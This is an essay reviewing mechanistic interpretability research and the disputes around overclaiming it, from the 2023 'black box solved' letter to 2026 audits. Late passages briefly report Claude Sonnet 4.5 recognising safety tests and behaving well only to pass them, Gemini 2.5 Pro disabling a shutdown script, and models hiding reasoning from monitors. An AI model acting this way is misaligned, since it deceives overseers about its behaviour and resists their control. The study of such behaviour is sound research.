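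Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made the same claim to the Senate on December 6, 2023, at a forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios." He wrote in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem." The claim was prepared in advance. According to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), the organizers had asked participants to submit up to five pages before the event.

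The firm also sent written evidence to a House of Lords committee studying large language models. If Anyone Builds It attributes the same sentence to this document and to the letter to Biden. The firm had adapted other parts from its American material. Casado, for example, had warned senators that competition with China threatened "America's place as a technological beacon." *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* describes the UK as the beacon instead. The three documents are therefore better counted as one claim sent to three audiences than as three separate judgments about the science.

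### Why the firm needed the claim

The sentence was a small part of an argument against restricting open-source AI. Casado compared open source to peer review because thousands or even millions of people can search each line of code for flaws. The comparison is reasonable for ordinary software, which people can read, but nobody can check a language model's parameters line by line. Casado told senators that the black box problem had been solved, and unless that is true, his argument works much less well for AI.

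He could have made the weaker but true argument that anyone can study the internals of an open model without asking its developer, which outsiders can't do with Claude. This is a good reason to keep some models open even though nobody fully understands them.

The firm also had money at stake. Casado had helped lead the opposition to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for large AI models, which the governor vetoed. Fortune (2024) quoted him a few months later as saying, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias." He was talking about venture capitalists' role in the regulation debate, not about this claim.

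### What other witnesses told the Senate that day

Senators had easy access to a different view. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, among the speakers.

In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), Kaplan called mechanistic interpretability "a very difficult problem," although he was optimistic about progress. He hoped it "may eventually" let auditors check a model for unsafe parts, in something like a code review. Casado told the same senators that this kind of inspection already worked.

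Russell was more pessimistic than either of them. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he described the internals of large language models as "largely impossible to understand." He wanted developers to show regulators that their systems were safe before release, and argued that open-source models greatly increased the risks, partly because anyone can easily remove their safeguards. If Casado had been right about the black box problem, one of Russell's main reasons for strict rules would have been out of date.

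Kaplan also wrote that researchers understood significantly more than they had a year earlier, and gave the mechanisms behind memorization and copying as examples. A senator who read all three statements would have seen the problem described as nearly hopeless, difficult and already solved. Kaplan, who called it difficult, was the only one of the three whose company was known for this research.

### The responses and the admissions

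Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. In remarks quoted by If Anyone Builds It, he also called it "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation." Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher known for work on sparse autoencoders, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say people don't understand how neural networks work.

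The criticism soon spread beyond researchers. In late February, the blogger Scott Alexander included the House of Lords evidence in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2024* (2024). He acknowledged some promising early research but thought no AI researcher would support the claim. He suggested that the firm either didn't understand the basics of a field it was investing in or was committing perjury. Showing perjury would require evidence that somebody at the firm knew the claim was false, and none has emerged.

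Casado later acknowledged, when pressed, that the statement wasn't true. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter he had signed, and described the claim as "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue." People who sign an open letter usually support its main demand, in this case protecting open-source AI, but a signature is weak evidence that they believe every sentence. LeCun's signature is harder to excuse, because he is one of the best-known machine learning researchers in the world and the kind of person Nanda had in mind.

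Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that, as far as they knew, neither the firm nor any of the signatories had contacted the US or UK government to correct the record. They may have missed a private correction. But the copy of Casado's statement on a Senate website contains the sentence without any correction, so someone who found it there would not see an admission made elsewhere.

### How far from solved was it?

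In a demonstration from late 2024, about a year after the letter, researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, investigated why a small version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, would say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Many chatbots made this error at the time. The researchers had already recorded which texts most strongly activated each of the model's neurons, and had trained another model to summarize the results in English.

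When Llama compared the two numbers, some of the most active positions were linked to the September 11 attacks, to dates in general and to Bible verses. This made sense of the mistake, because September 11 comes after September 9, and verse 11 comes after verse 9. When the researchers suppressed these activations, Llama gave the right answer.

Yudkowsky started applauding when he saw this, because he had never watched anyone directly debug a language model's thinking. But he pointed out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. He and Soares compared language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the full meaning of every number in it, whereas the Transluce team had found only some topics associated with each position. Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that interpretability was between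 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to where it needed to be. That range is too wide to be much use as a measurement, but even 1/50 is far from "resolved."

The demonstration also supports the weaker case for open models, because Transluce could examine Llama's activations only because Meta had released its parameters.

Researchers still describe the problem as open. Nanda, several Anthropic researchers and Stephen Casper, a critic of Anthropic, co-wrote a review of open problems with Sharkey and others that appeared in a journal in September 2025. They disagree about a lot, including the value of Anthropic's methods, but none of them thinks the field's work is finished.

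### The House of Lords was not persuaded

In its account of how models work, *Large language models and generative AI* (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, 2024), published on February 2, contradicted the claim without mentioning it. The committee explained that people call a model a black box because "it is not always possible to trace exactly how" it gets from an input to an output, and added that researchers were trying to improve this.

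The committee also listed black-box processes among the reasons it was unclear how soon language models should be used in high-stakes settings, such as critical national infrastructure. It thought some improvement in interpretability was highly likely within three years, which suggests it did not consider the problem solved. These passages cited evidence from other organizations, including the Royal Academy of Engineering, Microsoft and Google.

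The committee did cite Andreessen Horowitz's evidence on the risks of a market dominated by closed models, and quoted the firm's warning against letting large AI businesses form a "government-protected cartel." It also recommended that regulation should not stifle low-risk open models. This was close to what the firm wanted, but the reason the committee gave was fair competition, not the firm's claim about the black box.

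For this inquiry, the committee heard from 41 expert witnesses, reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence and was advised by Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, so it was hard to mislead. A busy official who read only the firm's letter would have been in a much weaker position. The committee warned that officials who lack technical knowledge can come to rely on a narrow pool of private-sector expertise.

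The claim doesn't seem to have had a lasting effect in Washington either, since the AI Action Plan, written under a different president, treated the problem as unsolved.

### Did interpretability publicity cause it?

In May 2024, on the day Anthropic published its paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, Casper wrote that the way the company presents its interpretability research has real consequences. He said one of them seemed to be a policy memo that dismissed AI safety advocates by claiming that interpretability was solved.

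A commenter assumed he meant Andreessen Horowitz's claim and called the criticism unfair. The commenter thought Anthropic was overstating how useful its methods were, but said it had always been clear that the problem was far from solved, so the mistake was Andreessen Horowitz's. Another thought the firm had lied to governments rather than been misled by anyone's hype.

Casper agreed that Anthropic's researchers do a good job of saying how much remains to be done. But he replied that when people in government believe interpretability has been solved, someone has to ask where they got the idea. He expected broad statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" to contribute to this belief. He thought it was at least somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, so that people with an agenda can't easily misuse their words.

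Casper and the commenter both used evidence that came after Andreessen Horowitz's letter to Biden. Casper's example of a broad statement came from the May 2024 paper. The commenter's evidence that Anthropic had been careful came from the same paper and from an interview Chris Olah gave the New York Times when the paper came out. Andreessen Horowitz had sent the letter more than six months earlier, so neither the paper nor Golden Gate Claude can have influenced it.

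Anthropic's one-layer-model paper is the obvious alternative. It came out on October 4, 2023, about a month before the letter, which fits the phrase "recent advancements." That autumn, part of an episode of the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* also covered three ways in which researchers were "unlocking that black box." The same episode discussed a manifesto Marc Andreessen published that October, so people at his firm had a reason to listen. Someone there could easily have heard it and come away with an exaggerated idea of the research, but there's no evidence that anyone did.

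Anthropic's statements from 2023 gave little support to the claim. The October paper was about a network far simpler than any commercial chatbot, and Anthropic admitted the same year that it couldn't explain why trained networks behave as they do. Kaplan's statement to the Senate in December was similarly cautious. Anyone who concluded from Anthropic's 2023 research that the black box problem was solved had probably read little more than a headline.

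The firm's wording doesn't help identify the source of its claim. The firm named no company, paper or method, and used none of the field's distinctive terms, such as "feature." Casado wrote that critics considered models' reasoning not "explainable," a much broader term, so he may not have been thinking of mechanistic interpretability. According to reports, he and Carmack admitted that the claim was wrong but didn't say where it came from. The only evidence for Casper's suggestion is therefore the timing, which is equally consistent with the firm having exaggerated other AI news or having checked nothing.

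Whether Casper's advice about defensive writing would have helped depends on how the claim got into the letter. If someone at the firm misread a headline, a blunter headline might have prevented the mistake. If someone wanted to dismiss an awkward objection and didn't look into it, more caveats from Anthropic would not have changed the letter, though they would have made it easier to rebut. Carmack's admission that he hadn't read the letter properly makes carelessness believable, at least among the signatories, but it is weaker evidence about whoever wrote the sentence.

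Casper conceded that writing defensively takes a lot of effort and might not be worth it. Kaplan's statement to the Senate was about as careful as anyone could ask, but that care could help only the senators who read it alongside Casado's.

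## Do AI companies overclaim how well they understand their models?

Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies but doesn't study what happens inside their models, claimed that the black box problem was solved. The companies that do this research have rarely said anything as plainly false. Critics mostly accuse them of giving a false impression with accurate or nearly accurate statements, which is harder to prove.

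### Three ways to mislead

A company can mislead people about its research in at least three ways:

- False statements: the company says something that its own evidence contradicts. Anthropic came close to this when it wrote that Claude combines facts to find the capital of Texas "rather than regurgitating" an answer, because its paper had found a shortcut alongside the reasoning.
- True statements that invite a false inference: "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models," a line from Anthropic's 2024 paper, is true, because they produced many such features. But a reader could easily take it to mean that the features cover the whole model, or that they are the concepts the model really uses.
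- Misleading selection: every published example is accurate, but the researchers chose the ones that worked. Readers then expect the method to work more often than it does.

Anyone can check whether a statement is false by comparing it with the research. To show that a true statement misled people, a critic would have to find out what readers concluded from it, and nobody seems to have measured this. Publishing selected examples is misleading only if the unpublished ones are worse, so a critic needs to know how well the method works on examples that its developers didn't pick.

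### Casper's ten predictions

On May 5, 2024, Stephen Casper of MIT made ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders and gave a probability for each. The paper came out 16 days later, and Casper judged that it had fulfilled three of them. One was a proof of concept on a useful kind of task, which he credited because the researchers had found features relevant to safety. The researchers had not shown that they could remove a harmful behavior as well as competing techniques could, so he did not credit that prediction.

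Casper then scored the paper. For a prediction with probability p, it earned 1 − p points if it did the thing he had described and lost p points if it didn't. The total was −0.74. Under this rule, the score is just the number of fulfilled predictions minus the sum of the probabilities:

3 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) = −0.74

Casper's probabilities add up to 3.74, so he had expected the paper to do between three and four of the ten things, and it did three.

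This is a small shortfall, and the rule can give a negative score even when every prediction turns out the way the forecaster thought more likely. Suppose Casper had given three predictions a 90% chance and the other seven a 15% chance. If the three likely ones came true and the rest didn't, the score would be 3 × 0.1 − 7 × 0.15 = −0.75. In his real forecasts, too, everything he rated above 50% happened and nothing he rated below 50% did. The score also measures what the researchers achieved rather than whether they overclaimed in describing it.

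Casper also had objections that don't depend on the score. He thought the paper was full of "brilliant experiments" but relied on cherry-picked examples and "streetlight demos," a name taken from the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Anthropic's researchers had looked through the features and then shown what they could do with some of them. Casper would have preferred them to choose a list of changes to the model first and then try to make those changes with the autoencoder. This is closer to how an engineer would use the method, because someone who needs to stop a model from giving dangerous advice can't switch to an easier target.

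Casper also wanted a baseline comparison, because the paper didn't show that features were competitive with the many existing ways to change a model's behavior. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult, since training an autoencoder takes a lot of computing power before anyone can use it. He added that peer review normally catches such problems but that Anthropic didn't take part in it. Some Anthropic researchers have since co-written the peer-reviewed survey of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, though that isn't the same as submitting their own results for peer review.

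Casper's most serious suggestion was "safety washing," which means presenting work as a contribution to safety mainly to improve one's reputation. He had noticed that Anthropic and its employees promoted each release with a batch of posts, which always seemed to announce groundbreaking progress while adding that more remained to be done. He wrote only that he was "starting to wonder" how far safety washing explained the team's agenda. He had no direct evidence of the company's motives, and a company could exaggerate its results while sincerely trying to make AI safer.

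### How readers answered Casper

Several people defended Anthropic in the comments. One pointed out that nobody had known whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large commercial model, or whether they would work better or worse than on small models. Independent researchers could not test this themselves, though they could run many of the tests Casper wanted.

Outsiders couldn't test Anthropic's method on Claude 3 Sonnet, which is a good reason for Anthropic to have tested scale first. It is a weaker excuse for leaving out baselines, because outsiders couldn't run those comparisons on Claude 3 Sonnet either. They had to use small open models. AxBench (Wu et al.), published eight months later, did this and found that prompting beat feature steering by a wide margin.

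Other commenters pointed to Anthropic's stated caveats, and Casper acknowledged that the company's researchers were open about how much remained to be done. But Anthropic's public posts left out some of the most informative caveats, so people who read only the posts would have missed them.

The commenters also saw some value in the attention. One thought that eye-catching results build excitement for the field. Another argued that hype attracts criticism, so a company that wants to know its weaknesses might reasonably "paint a giant target" on its back. This argument has some merit, since researchers elsewhere did go on to test autoencoders hard. But their negative results came months later and probably didn't reach many of the people who had enjoyed Golden Gate Claude.

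One of Anthropic's defenders said they would be more inclined to agree with Casper if the company made no significant progress within a year on testing how robust its approach was. By that standard Anthropic did reasonably well. In October 2024 it published its study of 29 features, which included the unwelcome side effects of steering them. In March 2025 it reported the exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden flaw. Someone else had set the task, so the exercise avoided the streetlight problem. It also included a baseline, semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning. One of the researchers later wrote that semantic search had done well enough to make the autoencoders' success less impressive.

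### Is the goal itself a mistake?

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott criticized mechanistic interpretability as a whole in their AI Frontiers article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that it rests on the unproven assumption that models reason by specific processes a person could grasp. They compared AI models to the weather and other complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly. Meteorologists don't predict a storm by tracing every molecule. Similarly, a driver often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small factors contributed.

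Their best argument is about size. The parameters of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can easily hold in mind may be a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is more than a billion times smaller. If so short a description captured what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. A short explanation would therefore have to leave out the rare cases, which are often where the risks are.

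This argument works well against the hope of explaining an entire model, but less well against explaining one answer. One sentence can describe the path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. That doesn't suggest that one sentence could describe Haiku, which can also answer millions of other questions. The point about rare cases still holds, since even a thousand such explanations wouldn't show what the model will do with an unusual request.

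Hendrycks and Hiscott also listed results that had excited researchers and then disappointed them. Saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model's decision, but they barely changed when researchers set whole layers of the model to random values. One neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to respond to a clear type of sentence, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried another dataset. (Casper had criticized Anthropic for not citing this study.) A DeepMind team spent months on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of neurons that seemed to be involved in one task, but the neurons worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

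Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and argued that it should receive fewer resources. They preferred representation engineering, in which researchers look for broad patterns across many neurons, such as one for honesty, and strengthen or weaken them without tracing circuits. Hendrycks has worked on this method, so he is comparing a rival program with his own. The two approaches are more alike than their essay suggests, because a sparse autoencoder feature is also a pattern across many neurons, and Anthropic strengthened one to make Golden Gate Claude.

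In their essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the companies chose a bad research goal, but they don't accuse any company of a specific false statement. Even if their criticism is right, it doesn't show that the companies misreported what they found. It would make optimistic forecasts look worse, especially Dario Amodei's bet on an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott replied to Amodei that a real MRI scan can't trace a person's thoughts neuron by neuron either.

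### A defender's concession

Three months later, Potts (2025) answered several such objections in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He wrote the essay for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic were organizing, so his first readers mostly already believed in the field.

Some people think the best models are too complex for anyone to explain usefully. Potts replied that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it only partly answers the argument from complexity. Researchers can repeat an experiment on a model exactly and measure every activation, which biologists can't do with living things, but this doesn't make the explanation any shorter.

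Potts offered a list of successes to those who think interpretability hasn't improved AI. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of examining an image classifier to design a better classifier. The discovery of induction heads, a mechanism that helps models continue repeated patterns, inspired better designs for another type of network. Potts also counted informal analysis of how networks behave, which he thought was behind all the major innovations. This definition is so broad that the field can hardly fail, and a reader of Anthropic's posts would probably have had a narrower one in mind.

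Potts mostly agreed with what he called the hardest-hitting objection, that interpretability is not helping with AI safety. His example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem from its behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit or feature responsible. Potts wrote that he still had no success story to point to, and that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

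This was a significant concession, because Anthropic had been presenting the research to the public as a route to safer AI. Anthropic usually said that the research might help with safety in the future, and Potts agreed. But he also advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety," which suggests that the early demonstrations had not yet shown a safety benefit.

### Google DeepMind tests its own method

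In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the kind of test that Casper had asked for. The team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they were better than simpler methods at a useful task. They tested how well each method detected harmful requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak.

The main baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on labeled examples. If x₁ to xₙ are the model's activations, the probe computes

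score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c

and treats a high score as a sign of harmful intent. Training sets the weights w and the constant c. The autoencoder version uses the same formula, but replaces the activations with the strengths of up to 50 selected features.

Smith and colleagues expected the features to do better on unfamiliar prompts because a probe that uses every activation can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. Limiting the probe to a few meaningful features should, in theory, make it rely on the concepts that matter.

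The researchers trained probes on layer 20 of a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, using 4,046 prompts. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, some of which contained new jailbreaks. The tests also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters without answering it. The researchers measured the chance that a probe would score a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

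The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

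Another test showed part of the reason. The researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. The probe's score fell by less than 0.001 on the training prompts but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones, which means it would put about one pair of prompts in 20 in the wrong order, instead of one in 1,000. Some of the information the probe needed was evidently in the part of the activations that the autoencoder doesn't capture. Anthropic could leave that part unchanged when it made Golden Gate Claude, but a safety monitor that relied on features would miss the information in it.

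The autoencoder was useful for revealing a flaw in the training data. One of its best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless training set contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. The researchers corrected the data before the final comparison, which helped the linear probe and made the autoencoder look somewhat less useful than it was.

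Even this advantage may not be unique. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could also detect accidental patterns and poor data. In their tests, features sometimes beat the baselines on an individual dataset, but the team found no way of combining the two that consistently beat the baselines alone.

Anthropic's researchers had a slightly better result when they tried to detect attempts to misuse biology. They found a small advantage for features when using each one's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues suspected that the relevant information was more spread out in that task than in theirs.

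Smith and colleagues deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They did not call the method useless, and they said they would not have changed course based on their own experiment alone, without similar results from other teams. They also couldn't tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn a concept of harmful intent or the model has no single such concept.

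Later evidence bears more directly on whether the features are real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data whose correct features the researchers already knew. Three of four leading autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance. Anthropic's 2024 autoencoders accounted for a roughly similar share, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a real model may be easier or harder than artificial data. Still, the test shows that a good reconstruction is weak evidence that researchers have found the model's own concepts.

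### "Easy to fool ourselves"

Google DeepMind's team changed its strategy more broadly in December 2025. In a July interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Neel Nanda had already moved away from the hope of completely reverse-engineering models. He and his colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach." They planned to choose problems that matter for safety and use whatever method worked, whether or not it involved looking inside the model.

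The team was unusually frank about its past work. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a small number of features. Nobody knew how much accuracy was enough or what it would allow researchers to do. The team concluded that it is "easy to fool ourselves when doing research" and that it would have learned faster by testing the method on practical tasks. Hendrycks thanked Nanda in the comments, noting that "most people pivot quietly," but also wrote that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

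The main example of the new approach came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a pattern for recognizing tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

This is close to the success story that Potts lacked a few months earlier. The researchers used the model's internals to repair a safety test that had stopped working, but they did it with a simple steering vector, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue for testing methods on concrete safety goals. The case is good evidence that looking inside models can help with safety, but it does little to support sparse autoencoders, the method that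 had received most of the publicity.

Sometimes the researchers could explain a model's behavior without examining its internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script meant to shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown, though the behavior had looked like a dangerous wish to survive. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

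One commenter objected to the change, arguing that demanding early practical results steers people away from fundamental discoveries, which nobody can plan in advance. The team accepted that this might be true and said some researchers should continue the ambitious work, but thought too many were already drawn to it because they found it intellectually satisfying.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

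A year later, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had also shifted over the previous year, from a long-term program aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team was also studying models at other levels of detail, roughly as Hendrycks and Hiscott had recommended.

Google DeepMind had explained its change partly by the failures of its earlier method. Lindsey put more weight on the growing need for interpretability. One concern was that developers might soon learn less from what models write, which could make methods that inspect activations directly more important. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.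 Another reason was the series of incidents in which AI systems had attacked real targets.

These reasons are believable, since the incidents were recent and serious, but urgency explains only why the team wanted results soon. If the team had been close to fully understanding its models, finishing that work might have been the quickest way to get those results. The change therefore suggests that full understanding was still far off, as Anthropic had said all along in its papers.

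Casper had asked Anthropic to apply its methods to practical safety problems, and Lindsey described a team doing that. This weakens the charge of safety washing, because it is harder to argue that the research was only for show. It doesn't settle what anyone's motives were in 2024, since a company concerned only with its reputation might make the same change after several embarrassing incidents.

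### Overclaiming or ordinary revision?

To call a company's statement an overclaim, a critic needs to show that it went beyond the evidence available at the time. If a method later disappoints people, that isn't enough to show its developers exaggerated, because scientists often believe in something, test it and change their minds.

By this standard, the retreat from sparse autoencoders looks mostly like ordinary revision. Smith and colleagues made a prediction, found that it was wrong and published the result against their own interest. Similarly, Kantamneni and colleagues wanted the autoencoders to succeed, but wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they were "initially tricked by promising results," which disappeared each time they found a strong enough baseline. If even researchers who were looking for weaknesses could make this mistake repeatedly, Anthropic's optimism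 in 2024 doesn't require a cynical explanation.

The missing baselines are harder to excuse. Casper noted that researchers had been calling for useful and competitive applications for most of a decade, so the need for them was known before 2025. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged this gap in the paper, but Anthropic announced Golden Gate Claude without telling the public that an ordinary instruction might have had the same effect.

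The clearest overclaims can be identified without later research. Anthropic's March 2025 post left out the circuit-tracing method's modest success rate, the poems in which the researchers found no planning, and the shortcut to "Austin." The accompanying papers covered all three, so a few more sentences from them would have corrected the post.

### The newest strong claim

In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata wrote that researchers "can now understand most neurons" in models with up to trillions of parameters, a claim that depends heavily on what "understand" means. In preliminary checks on Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimated that about 90% of what he calls neuron poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A project he had started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

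If this holds up, it would be a remarkable change. It would also weaken Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument, because it would mean that large models do have parts a person can understand. But knowing a neuron's main function is still far from knowing how billions of parameters together produce an answer.

Cammarata called the essay a working hypothesis. He said the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job and whether one counts weak activations, and he warned against treating them as precise. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but pointed out that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to companies' private models. Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, also had a commercial interest, given the talks with OpenAI that The Information reported.

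### The record, claim by claim

A claim about finding a pattern needs much less evidence than a claim about following a computation or predicting behavior. This table compares some of the best-known claims with the evidence for them:

| Claim | Kind of understanding | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders produce interpretable features (Anthropic, 2024) | Finding | True of many features, but easily read as a claim to have found the model's own concepts |
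| Over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet (Amodei, 2025) | Finding | Overstated, since only about 12 million were ever active in the paper's sample |
| "A precise, surgical change" (Anthropic, 2024) | Changing | Good evidence that the feature caused the behavior, but "surgical" ignored possible side effects |
| Reasoning "rather than regurgitating" (Anthropic, 2025) | Following | False as a summary of the paper, which found both |
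| Claude plans its rhymes (Anthropic, 2025) | Following | True in some poems, but the post implied a general habit |
| "No evidence at all" of a calculation (Anthropic, 2025) | Following | True, but the method could have missed one |
| Mythos 5's words may not fully match its beliefs (Anthropic, 2026) | Finding | Cautious, and in line with weak evidence |
| Most neurons are understandable (Cammarata, 2026) | Finding | Promising, with rough numbers and stated caveats |
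| A reliable "MRI for AI" in five to ten years (Amodei, 2025) | Predicting | A forecast that nobody can judge before 2030 |

Anthropic's worst overclaims were about tracing a model's computation. The evidence there was the most complicated, and the public post simplified it the most. Its claims about changing a model's behavior hold up better. None of the companies claimed that it could already predict a model's behavior in untested situations from the model's internals. Amodei's forecast comes closest, but he presented it as a bet.

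The examples in the table are also a selection, and they mostly come from Anthropic, which has published more of this research for the public than its competitors. It has also published most of the caveats that critics now use against it. A company that understands its models less well than Anthropic may well avoid overclaiming by saying nothing about their internals.

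## How could a public demonstration state its limits better?

Anthropic could have corrected its March 2025 post by adding a few sentences from the papers, but Golden Gate Claude needed more evidence as well as better wording. Anthropic had published no figures on how often the altered model brought up the bridge, or on whether a prompt would have worked as well, so nobody could have given users this information. Researchers have proposed ways to improve both the evidence and the wording.

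### An audit of ten papers

When researchers change a feature and the model's behavior changes, they can say that the change had an effect. Stronger claims usually require an assumption. For example, to conclude that the bridge feature is how Claude itself represents the bridge, they must assume that the autoencoder found the model's own concepts rather than just one of many possible ways to divide up its activations.

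Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state such assumptions whenever they make a causal claim, as economists are expected to do. They audited ten papers to see whether this happens. They chose the papers deliberately, to cover four kinds of method and a mix of early and recent work, so the results can't show how common the problem is in the whole field. One person coded each paper on four questions. The sample included *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper behind Golden Gate Claude:

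| Question | All ten papers | Templeton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 8 imply one, 2 make one openly | Implied |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all | Not at all |
| Did the researchers run a test that could have proved an assumption wrong? | 0 yes, 3 partly, 7 no | No |
| Do they offer a good test result as causal support without stating the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | Yes |

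The two papers that avoided the last problem were both critiques of interpretability methods.

The second verdict on *Scaling Monosemanticity*, "not at all," seems too harsh. "Partly" looks closer, because Templeton and colleagues named two hypotheses that their method relies on, including superposition, and introduced the method with the words "If one believes these hypotheses." They later admitted that the theory "still isn't that tested." Lin and Liu also misdescribed another paper in their sample, identifying the one-layer model that Anthropic studied in 2023 as GPT-2.

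The audit was then extended to 30 papers, and two coders again found no dedicated section on assumptions. But they saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and year, and an abstract would rarely show whether a paper has such a section. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on how well papers disclosed their assumptions, compared with a little over 40% expected by chance. They often disagreed about whether an informal remark about limitations should count, and the same difficulty arises with *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

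The audit is therefore weak evidence about how often researchers leave out assumptions, but the argument for stating them doesn't depend on how often that happens. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a large autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This makes it harder to assume that an autoencoder finds the single correct set of concepts in a model.

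Lin and Liu want researchers to state in each paper's abstract whether they make a causal claim and on what basis. In the main text, researchers would number their assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain what changes if the assumptions are wrong. A public post wouldn't need all this. When Anthropic told the public in 2024 that the features it had found were probably a faithful part of how Claude represents the world, it could have added that it had no rigorous way to check.

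### Decide in advance what counts as failure

Researchers can set numerical thresholds before they analyze a model, so that they can't quietly lower their standards later. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four for a tiny network (104,448 parameters) that tracks nested brackets. One required the network to closely match an exact algorithm for the task. The average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer, had to be below 0.0001, which means a typical p of about 99.99%.

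The result was 1.74 times the threshold, or about 99.98%. McCann had to report it as a near miss, though most people would have called it a success.

The other three tests passed automatically, as McCann openly explains. One compared the network's parameters with an explanation built from those same parameters. The other two required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of changing parts of the network. The prediction method McCann had planned to use did badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five versions of the network. McCann replaced it with one that matches the measured effect almost by definition.

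The switch had a good technical reason, but it shows that a threshold isn't enough by itself. Researchers also need to commit to a measurement method and choose a test that the explanation could fail. McCann ran such a test by using the explanation of one network to predict effects in separately trained ones, and the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

### Try the explanation somewhere new

A part of a model can pass several tests in one setting and still not do what researchers think it does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads, the units that make up a model's attention layers. One head in a Qwen model seemed to help with adding and subtracting clock times. Removing it made the model worse at this task, and its activations contained readable information about the task. When a group of five heads that included it was removed,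 restoring this head's activations while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

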